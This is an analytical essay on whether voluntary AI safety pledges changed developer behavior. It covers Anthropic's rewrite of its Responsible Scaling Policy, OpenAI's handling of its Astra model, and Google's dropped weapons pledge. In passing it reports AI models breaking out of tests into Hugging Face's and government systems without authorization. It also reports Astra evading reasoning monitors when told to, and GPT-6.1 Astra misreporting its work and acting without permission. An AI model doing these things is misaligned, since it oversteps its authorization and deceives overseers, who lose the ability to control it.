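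Suppose signatories met 40 percent of the indicators before the pledge and 52 percent afterwards, while similar companies that never signed went from 38 to 48 percent. The signatories would probably have gained 10 of their 12 points without the pledge, leaving only 2 that could be due to it. Nobody has collected these figures. Wang and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the companies acted differently because of their commitments, and they recommend that future pledges require companies to report on this.

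Differences among the signatories don't show whether the pledges changed behavior. The seven companies that signed first scored an average of 69 percent, compared with 42.5 percent for the eight that signed in September 2023. The first group had two more months, but both groups had at least 15 months before the scoring ended, so the extra time is unlikely to explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises matched the first group's existing business more closely. Some of the commitments made little sense for companies that mostly do not develop models.

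The Safety Index also covers two companies that never signed the Seoul commitments, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Neither has published a framework, while five of the seven signatories it covers have. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the pledge can't have caused them to write one. Of the other four signatories, Meta and xAI published a framework and Z.ai and Mistral did not. Meta and xAI published theirs in the days before the Paris summit or as it opened, which suggests that the deadline at least affected the timing. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are both Chinese and work under different rules, so they are a poor guide to what Meta and xAI would have done without a pledge.

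## What happened when promises to pause became expensive?

AI developers mostly rewrote their pause commitments. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards are in place, which makes it the most expensive promise in a safety framework. Anthropic made the clearest one in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026, before it ever had to pause. By then, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their promises depend partly on what rivals did. Anthropic lost some trust among people who work on AI safety because of the change. There is little public evidence that any of these companies lost staff, customers or investors over their revisions.

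### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The company put its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Each level required stricter safeguards against theft and misuse than the one below, and Anthropic promised to stop if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready.

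Anthropic's testing rules were meant to make it stop before a model became dangerous. The company would test a model each time its "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed for the tests to raise an alarm while the model was still a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level, so a model that passed one test should not become dangerous before the next.

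Anthropic took its promise to pause seriously. It committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it expected the ASL-3 requirements to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, it advertised the pause commitment as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

At first, Anthropic held that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for its own to do so, as it wrote in a footnote to its 2023 policy. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions, but only after consulting governments.

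The second version, in October 2024, extended this exception, written for rogue states, to cover competing developers as well. Under a new footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The company reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to act.

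Two smaller changes followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the ASL-4 tests before it built ASL-3 models. In May, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that they added little to the risk. That may be true, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month that it first had to meet it. Its May 2025 policy still opened with the main promise.

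### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The board approved it unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes a TIME report. The table compares the wording of the three main versions.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If safeguards are not ready** | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | "we will restrict model deployment and further scaling" | On the strongest safeguards: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
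| **If rivals are careless** | Their risky models do "not mean it is acceptable for ours" | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| **Safeguards for later models** | "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models" | "We are currently working on defining any further Capability Thresholds" | A specific list of controls "is overly rigid" |

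Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards, such as its filters for requests about biological weapons, and added the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap described earlier. If the company cites the risk from other developers' models as part of its reason for going ahead, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve the Risk Report.

Anthropic also dropped or weakened commitments other than the pause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI. The new policy removes the threshold for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, at which Anthropic had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable. Security strong enough to stop hackers working for a state is now only a recommendation to the whole industry. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards,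 which it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead, whereas it used to start with strong ones that it could lower if rivals were careless.

The roadmap has produced at least one early result. Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal method of defeating its own weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, using an automated system. The goal wasn't trivial, since Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" about this research problem. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and reaching it did not require the company to hold back a product.

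### Would rivals have stopped?

Anthropic published its reasons along with the new policy. Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the rewrite for about a year and led the drafting, gave a longer account of his own.

The main argument is that careless rivals would set the pace. Anthropic adds that a careful developer that fell behind could no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky is more pessimistic about this collective-action problem than Han and colleagues. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity and could not be brought into a joint one.

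That is a good argument against promising to stop regardless of what others do. But since 2024 Anthropic had not quite promised that, because its escape clause already applied when a rival was careless. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz stresses that the old clause let Anthropic follow a reckless competitor across a threshold, whereas the new policy lets it cross first. He is mostly right, although Anthropic would still have to delay if it had clear evidence that nobody else was close.

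Karnofsky preferred to revise the policy early and explain why, rather than keep the promise and use the escape clause if the time came. He expected that using the clause would cause no public alarm and would teach other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Williams and Freund add that the clause gave Anthropic an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.

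Both answers are reasonable, but they concern a situation that Anthropic admitted "has not yet arisen". The company gave up its promise because of a forecast, and later events only partly support that forecast. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but it argued for slowing down. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. So a leading developer can apparently slow down alone for some weeks, though Karnofsky was worried about a pause that might last years.

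### Unclear thresholds and impossible safeguards

Anthropic also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed its thresholds. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Stronger models are also available before such trials end.

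Anthropic had originally hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but "we can't rule it out" persuades few people. The same uncertainty is a weaker reason for dropping the pause, because the 2024 policy required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous if it could not show that the model was safe. That rule worked in May 2025, when Anthropic followed it by adding the ASL-3 safeguards, a precaution it could manage.

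Meeting the security requirements at higher levels would be unaffordable, and Anthropic argues that it might even be impossible. The company cites a report on protecting model weights from theft by RAND, an American research organisation, which judged its highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. However, Williams and Freund identify the standard that Anthropic moved to its list of recommendations as SL4, one level lower, and RAND's judgment about SL5 doesn't show that SL4 is impossible. More relevantly, Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect models against state-backed attackers within about two years, except by pausing or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

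But Anthropic had made the promise for this situation. In 2023 it promised to pause whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to make them safe, and it warned that higher safety levels might require research breakthroughs. It also foresaw that other companies might build dangerous models. It does seem to have been surprised by how ambiguous the tests were and how little the American government did. Rachel, the runner in the earlier example, might stop at mile six because her knee is worse than she knew, or because running at mile six always hurts. Anthropic likewise seems to have had both unexpected and foreseeable reasons.

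### When a penalty distorts the measurement

Karnofsky argues that the old policy made honest testing harder. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, at enormous cost and, in his view, with little benefit to the public. He felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments, but he did not want it to keep working under that pressure.

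Suppose that the company's experts put the probability that a model is dangerous at *p*. Let *M* be what the company would lose by wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and *D* what it would cost to declare the model dangerous. A company that considers only its own losses will declare the model dangerous if

*p* × *M* > *D*, or in other words if *p* > *D*/*M*.

Let *M* be $10 billion. If declaring the model dangerous means installing filters for $100 million, the company will do so once the probability of danger passes 1 percent. If it means a pause costing $6 billion, the company will wait until the probability passes 60 percent. A model with a 30 percent chance of being dangerous would therefore get filters under the mild rule and nothing under the strict one. This can happen without anyone lying if the experts demand stronger proof when declaring the model dangerous would cost more, which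 is easy to do when the tests are ambiguous.

Social scientists call the general problem Campbell's law: the more depends on an indicator, the greater the pressure to corrupt it. A school that loses money when its pupils do badly in a test has a reason to teach to the test. The same problem would have ruined the smoking trial in the Philippines if the bank had let smokers report their own results instead of testing them.

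A company can therefore reduce the distortion by lowering the penalty or by giving the measurement to someone who would not bear the penalty. Anthropic mainly lowered the penalty. Version 3.0 required an outside review only in the narrow circumstances described earlier. Karnofsky defends this on the grounds that few qualified reviewers are free of ties to Anthropic, and that the company would have little recourse against an unreasonable one because it could not argue about secret details in public. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could have encouraged independent review organisations to form by promising to work with them. Their argument is better, because if the main problem was pressure on the company's own judges, the obvious remedy was to find other judges.

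Lowering the penalty has a drawback too. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes from the TIME report, liked the new emphasis on publishing risks but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. A Risk Report may be more candid because nothing drastic follows from it, but that may also make it easier to ignore.

### The complaint about broken trust

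Critics were angry about what Anthropic's staff had told people. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which someone complained that the first policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence containing the pause commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Strotz opened his paper on precommitment with the same image, taken from the story of Odysseus.

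Hubinger replied that he had only meant the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. His colleague Drake Thomas conceded more, writing that many employees, including himself, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgment.

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accused Anthropic of using the promise to recruit people who cared about safety and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments might have considered stricter rules. Thomas accepts that the policy played some part in recruitment. He disputes the other charge, saying the policy was meant to show that if-then commitments worked and so make them easier to write into law. The recruitment charge resembles what Leike said about OpenAI's promise of computing power, which also helped keep staff while it lasted.

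These critics object to the idea that breaking a promise should have no consequences if the reason is good. Few of them wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had promised to. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable", and Mowshowitz thanked the company for announcing the change before it had to break its word. Mowshowitz now wants Anthropic to describe what it is "intending" to do and to stop using the word "committed".

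Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that a company does wrong by loosening a promise. Mowshowitz replies that anger at loosened promises was the enforcement mechanism. He is right about how such a pledge works, because Anthropic had put up no deposit and other people's disapproval was most of what it stood to lose. If the public learns to treat every revision as routine, a company that makes a similar promise in future will have less to lose by loosening it. Karnofsky's wish makes sense for a policy meant as a plan, but it would remove most of what makes a commitment device binding.

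### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that broke a promise to pause would have faced a public outcry, and they doubt that a report admitting to high risk would provoke one. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they consider the collective-action problem real.

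In their analysis, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and then invoke the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something else. They prefer the last option because they would rather have an honest policy than one the company would not follow. They give Anthropic credit for reporting on models that it uses only internally, which no other leading developer did in a structured way. They also think it could have promised more with little sacrifice, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

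Their comparison assumes that the old promise was already worth little. It was probably worth something as long as employees and rivals were unsure whether Anthropic would keep it, because even a one-in-five chance of a pause gives managers a reason to finish the safeguards early. Karnofsky himself credits the old policy with making the company build stronger safeguards. He expects embarrassment over missed goals to create most of the same pressure.

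Williams, Freund and Mowshowitz fear that other companies will copy Anthropic's retreat without copying its Risk Reports. Companies do copy each other, as when OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. But both companies had loosened their promises a year before Anthropic did in February 2026, so Anthropic didn't start the retreat.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

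Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower in each of four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and added the clause, described earlier, about careless rivals.

In 2024, OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other three categories. When it stopped tracking persuasion, it therefore dropped the category in which that model had come closest to the limit, though the rating was still a full level away from blocking a release. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for the change, because it wanted to reserve the framework for severe harms that it could measure, and persuasion is hard to measure. It said it would address persuasion in other ways,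 such as restricting the use of its models in political campaigns. But restrictions on users do not oblige the company to hold back a model that turns out to be dangerously persuasive.

OpenAI's clause about rivals is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which did not require Anthropic to stay more protective than its rival. The clause did not prevent OpenAI from pausing some of its work in 2026, which the next section discusses.

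Google DeepMind's original promise was softer than Anthropic's. In May 2024 it promised to put a model on hold, or take additional precautions, if the model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it recast its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did. Anthropic made almost the same change a year later and met with far more anger, perhaps because it had promised more. If so, a company that makes a vague promise also faces less anger when it weakens that promise.

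Meta's original framework, from February 2025, called for stopping development of a model at the "critical" level of risk. But a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta could argue that it no longer had to stop once someone else's model offered the same help.

### Google's pledge against weapons

Google gave up a much simpler promise in February 2025, when it removed a list of uses of AI that it had said it would not pursue. It had published the list in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help protect national security.

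This pledge had no threshold to measure and no clause about rivals, so it was much easier to check than a promise to pause. It also lasted longer than any of the safety frameworks has so far. Employees had forced Google to make it, and dropping it was risky while they were likely to revolt again. But enforcing even a clear pledge takes people who want to do it, and by 2025 the threat of a revolt had apparently faded and military work had become more attractive to the industry.

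### What the revisions cost

Employees are the people most likely to penalize an AI company for breaking a promise. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of one of its responsible practices, and that rival companies take an interest in the practice once candidates tell them it was the reason. If he is right, abandoning a well-known practice should make recruiting harder. There are no public figures on how many people left Anthropic or turned it down because of the new policy.

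The lack of visible departures does not prove that staff approved. According to Thomas, employees could follow discussions of something like the new policy from January 2025, so those who objected had a year to leave quietly or change their minds. Habryka adds that some of the senior employees who had vouched for the old policy had become very rich from their work at the company, which would make resigning in protest expensive.

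Customers had little reason to react. Most buy a model for what it can do, like the people in the earlier example who buy paint from a polluter, and a future risk to the public does not make the product worse. Any reaction would also be hard to isolate, because around the same time Anthropic was in a public confrontation with the American Department of War, for which even Mowshowitz gave it credit. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) places that half-year in a timeline that runs from a 19,000-word warning essay to a "White House shutdown".

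Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in February 2026, so there was no share price to show how investors reacted to its decision. Its record share offering nine months later doesn't show this either. The price reflected the company's sales, its models and the market's enthusiasm for AI, and it might have been higher or lower if Anthropic had kept its promise. Google dropped its weapons pledge on the day its publicly traded parent company, Alphabet, published quarterly results. Alphabet's shares fell by about 7 percent the next day, but commentators blamed disappointing cloud revenue and heavy spending plans.

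*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news that it was delaying its next model. This doesn't support the idea that shareholders punish any slowdown, but one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence. The delay was also only about six weeks, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), although Amodei called that "very substantial".

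Regulators had no obvious breach to punish, since the promises were voluntary and the companies had reserved the right to change them. Anthropic cites laws in California, New York and the European Union as successes of its first policy. These laws require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but Karnofsky acknowledges that no government has come close to requiring a developer to pause.

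The clearest loss of trust is among people who follow AI safety closely. In November 2026, Nolan's article described mounting criticism from the community that Anthropic "once counted as its closest ally". The February change was only one cause. By November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was also criticizing a draft law the company had written, though he praised the company for taking stands on other matters that hurt its own interests. These critics buy few of Anthropic's products, but the company recruits from this group and needs some of them to review its Risk Reports. The less they trust its promises, the more evidence they are likely to demand before they accept its judgment that a model is safe.

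## Has a safety pledge ever changed what a developer did?

A safety pledge has probably changed what a developer did, though there are few cases and none is conclusive. The best candidate is Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which seem to be stronger than they would have been without its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's framework also shaped how the company handled its Astra model in August 2026, but it probably did not cause the widely reported two-week pause in training. When OpenAI cancelled a later version of Astra, it did not publicly attribute the decision to a written commitment. Anthropic lost a military contract because it kept to limits it had stated, but those limits were not part of its safety framework.

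A developer can keep a pledge that makes no difference to what it does. Let *m* be the value of its other reasons for holding back, such as fear of an accident or of losing staff. Let *s* be its stake in the pledge, and *c* the cost of holding back. The pledge decides the matter only if

*m* < *c* < *m* + *s*.

Suppose a delay would cost a developer $100 million, and breaking its safety pledge would cost it $50 million in goodwill. If its other reasons to delay are worth $60 million, it will delay with the pledge but not without it. If a public accident makes those other reasons worth $150 million, it will delay even without the pledge. Developers are most likely to stop work after an accident, so the most visible acts of restraint can be the weakest evidence that pledges work.

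### Anthropic's filters against weapons requests

Anthropic added its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because its policy required them once it could no longer show that the risk was low. The best known are classifiers, programs that screen conversations with the model and block dangerous ones. They have to withstand jailbreaks, prompts users design to get around a model's restrictions.

Holden Karnofsky, who has advised on the policy since about a year after Anthropic adopted it, believes the company would not have made its models this resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. He says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy.

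Inventing the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit them into the product and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. Partner companies that sell access to the models had to run the same classifiers. These people worked for different managers, had other priorities and disagreed about what was dangerous.

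This kind of work fails if any one group neglects it, so a modest improvement in each group's reliability can make a large difference to the result. If six groups must all do their part and each has an 80 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all six do is only 26 percent. If a public goal raises each group's chance to 95 percent, the chance that all six do their part rises to 74 percent.

According to Karnofsky, the policy provided that push by making it common knowledge that the company's leaders wanted the safeguards. One official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, took part in the relevant decisions across departments. Anthropic also published a report on the safeguards, and when staff considered changing the filters, they often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research was public too,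 but few people on the team that depended on it had the standing to insist that the company keep it.

Karnofsky led the rewrite that dropped the pause commitment, so he has a reason to believe that a public goal changed the developer's behavior and that the threat of a pause did not. In May 2025 the policy restricted release until the safeguards were ready, so the goal and the threat applied together, and his testimony cannot separate their effects.

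His account is more credible because he also describes the policy's shortcomings. He is unsure whether the filters were worth the effort. He also worries that the policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a few security measures, notably limits on how much data can leave its network, and drew attention away from dull but useful improvements elsewhere. When the company turned to the next level of safeguards, the urgency disappeared. The requirements seemed so far out of reach that staff could either try long shots or keep making gradual improvements and hope. The policy threatened a pause at that level too, so the threat was evidently not enough to create urgency. The Indian data-entry workers and the Philippine savers described earlier differed in a similar way, since the workers set targets they could reach and most of the savers did not.

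Anthropic's choice of where to put its effort is also some evidence that its policy affected what it did. It built very strong protection for the few subjects the policy covered, and Karnofsky wonders whether moderate protection over a wider range would have been better. A company acting only on a general wish to be careful might have spread its effort more evenly. But biological weapons are among the most alarming things a model could help with, so Anthropic might have started there even without the policy.

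A month later, in June 2025, OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards as its models approached its framework's "High" threshold for biology, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Both companies may have acted because of their policies, or because they saw that their models were becoming dangerous and feared a scandal. Comparing them with a similar developer that had no policy would help to settle this, but all the leading American developers had one by then.

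### What OpenAI did about Astra

The Astra case left a much better public record because OpenAI published dated statements throughout. But its timing makes the effect of a pledge hard to isolate, because in July 2026 OpenAI models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped its riskiest research runs immediately after the incident |
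| Apparently by 4 August | Began a two-week pause in some training of its latest models |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and stopped Astra work that fell short of new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause, kept its largest planned training run on hold and announced a rewrite of its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
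| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |

The paused training was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI did not say when the pause began, but on 18 August it described the two-week pause as over and the hold on the largest run as continuing. The pause must therefore have begun by about 4 August. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, so the pause apparently started before the finding that is supposed to have triggered it. In its September statement, OpenAI said the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden the systems on which it trains models.

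### Did the framework require a pause?

Forlini (2026) reports in the Fortune article *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. That is a fair reading of the halt clause described earlier, although the framework's main text requires only sufficient safeguards during development.

In early August, however, OpenAI had concluded only that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. For models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level, its framework requires additional safeguards during development and does not mention a halt. On 7 August, OpenAI stopped the Astra work that did not meet the new controls and let the rest continue, which closely fits this requirement. The halt clause did apply once OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical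 level. But by then OpenAI had specified its safeguards and judged them sufficient, so the clause did not require it to stop any work.

The framework therefore seems to have required safeguards, and a pause only for work that lacked them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) is closer to this than Forlini, reporting that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. A stricter reader could object that a company that can't rule out a danger should act as if it were real. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to halt fully from 7 August, though a very short halt could have satisfied the clause's literal wording.

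### What the framework probably added

The framework's effect is easier to see in the steps that applied only to Astra. After the July incident, OpenAI began monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing in which sufficiently capable models used tools. On 7 August it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and imposed its strictest security rules on Astra work. The finding under the framework explains why OpenAI singled out Astra, whereas the July incident does not fully explain it because Astra was not involved.

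OpenAI might have taken special care with its most capable model anyway. But the framework set out what staff should test for, gave the result an official name and attached duties to it. OpenAI also announced the finding within a day and told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Without a published threshold, OpenAI could more easily have kept an ambiguous test result to itself.

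The precautions were expensive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Constantin describes this as a fifth of the machine, which overstates it because the 20 percent applies only to the monitored models. If those models use 30 percent of a company's computing power, monitoring them uses another 6 percent. Nobody outside the company can say how much the delays cost. Forlini's article cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the July incident at $4 million to $15 million, excluding lost training time.

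OpenAI's safeguards also improved before the release. In its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, up from 59 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced abilities to a small group of testers, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses received the model first. However, OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that the monitors read, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try. The company judged the overall protection good enough. So the framework probably affected the conditions of the release, but it did not stop OpenAI from releasing a model at the framework's highest danger level.

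### Other reasons to slow down

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's own timeline makes this hard to accept for the two-week pause, but the claim is plausible for the controls on Astra.

The company was also under pressure from its own staff. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the head of safety systems and several other senior safety and ethics staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. More than 1,100 employees of leading developers had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reason both to keep up with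 its rivals and to avoid another accident.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the pause by writing that "we always said we would take action" if models' abilities outran work on safety. He may have written this because he felt bound by past statements, or because he had decided to pause for other reasons and wanted to appear consistent.

Anthropic is the most useful comparison because in February it had dropped its own commitment to pause. Its models had also gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. In mid-August the company still maintained that it would not need to pause if it followed its safeguards. Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training too. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that the pause lasted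 several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments.

So two developers had similar accidents and made similar pauses, although only one still had a halt clause. This suggests that the accidents and the resulting alarm among staff were enough to cause a pause of a few weeks. The comparison is imperfect, since each company was watching the other and Anthropic still had a different kind of safety framework. It is also weak evidence about longer pauses, for which the other motives might not be enough.

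### Rewriting the framework in the same month

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when it drafted them. OpenAI had learned that a dangerous model can do harm before release, and it said it now required stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. A rewrite along those lines would make the pledge stricter. But a company that revises its rules the first time they apply also shows that it can loosen them when they next become inconvenient.

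The most informative detail in the new version will be whether OpenAI still commits to halting at the Critical level and, if so, whether the halt lasts until safeguards work or only until the company has specified them.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

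Jain did not say which bar she meant. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes her as referring to whether the model stayed within its authority and how it described its work to users. Neither matches a threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

The framework could have mattered indirectly. A successor to Astra was probably also at the Critical level in cybersecurity. If so, OpenAI would have needed to show that the model would not cause severe harm on its own initiative. OpenAI could argue, as the framework suggests, that the model consistently follows instructions, but that argument is weaker for a model that oversteps its instructions more often than the last one. OpenAI had also begun to require an alignment test before its staff could use such models internally, so an unpublished rule may have played a part. But Jain's public explanation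 did not rely on the framework or on such a rule.

Ordinary product judgment explains the decision at least as well. A programmer who can't trust a model's account of what it changed has to check everything, so the faults that worried the safety researchers would also have annoyed customers. OpenAI was already selling a less deceptive model and expected the next ones to be more capable, so it had less to lose by giving up this release.

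The timing also made a release unusually risky. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. The news about GPT-6.1 came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The cancellation is good evidence that researchers who raise safety concerns can stop a release at OpenAI, but weak evidence that a pledge gave them that power.

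### Anthropic's refusal to lift its military limits

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and lost a contract worth up to $200 million. The two sides had not resolved the dispute by September, when the Pentagon affirmed its ban on the company's Mythos model, according to Semafor.

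Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a developer giving up money to stand by something it had said. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment at about the same time, so the same leaders kept one costly position and abandoned another. Cost alone therefore can't explain which one they kept.

The military limits were a better commitment device in several ways. Nobody had to measure a model's abilities to know whether they applied. Anthropic's leaders could have broken them only by agreeing to new terms during a public dispute, with their employees watching, and could not have blamed an ambiguous test. The potential loss from keeping them was also limited. Losing one customer, even a powerful one, does not stop a company from developing its next model, whereas a long pause might let rivals overtake it for good.

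But the limits may have mattered less than the beliefs behind them. If Anthropic's leaders thought these uses were wrong, they might have refused even without a published limit. Refusing also probably helped Anthropic by pleasing some customers and many of the people it hopes to recruit. A published limit could still have helped the leaders present their refusal as keeping existing terms, and could have made a retreat more embarrassing. Google's old pledge against weapons was just as clear, but Google dropped it once its leaders no longer supported it.

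### How to separate a pledge from its motives

Dated internal records would help most in showing whether a pledge changed a decision. If OpenAI's records showed that managers planned to continue training Astra and changed the plan after the Safety Advisory Group cited the framework, that would be strong evidence that the framework mattered. If the managers had already decided to stop and only looked up the relevant clause while drafting the announcement, that would be evidence that the framework didn't influence the decision. An outside reviewer could check this without publishing secrets if the company kept drafts and recorded disagreements.

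Comparing similar risks could also help. Suppose a developer's framework covers biological weapons but omits a danger its staff consider equally serious. If the developer protects much more strongly against biological weapons, the pledge is a likely reason. Deleted promises allow another test. If Anthropic's work on protection against state-backed hackers slows now that this is only a recommendation, the old requirement probably affected that work. If the work continues at the same pace, the company's other motives were probably enough to sustain it.

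The most persuasive case would be a developer holding back a finished model for months because of a written clause, with no recent accident, staff revolt or fault noticeable to customers that could also explain the delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan quotes, wants developers to slow down in a "predictable, verifiable" way rather than through "ad hoc decisions". That would also help outsiders judge whether pledges work, because they would know in advance when a developer ought to stop.

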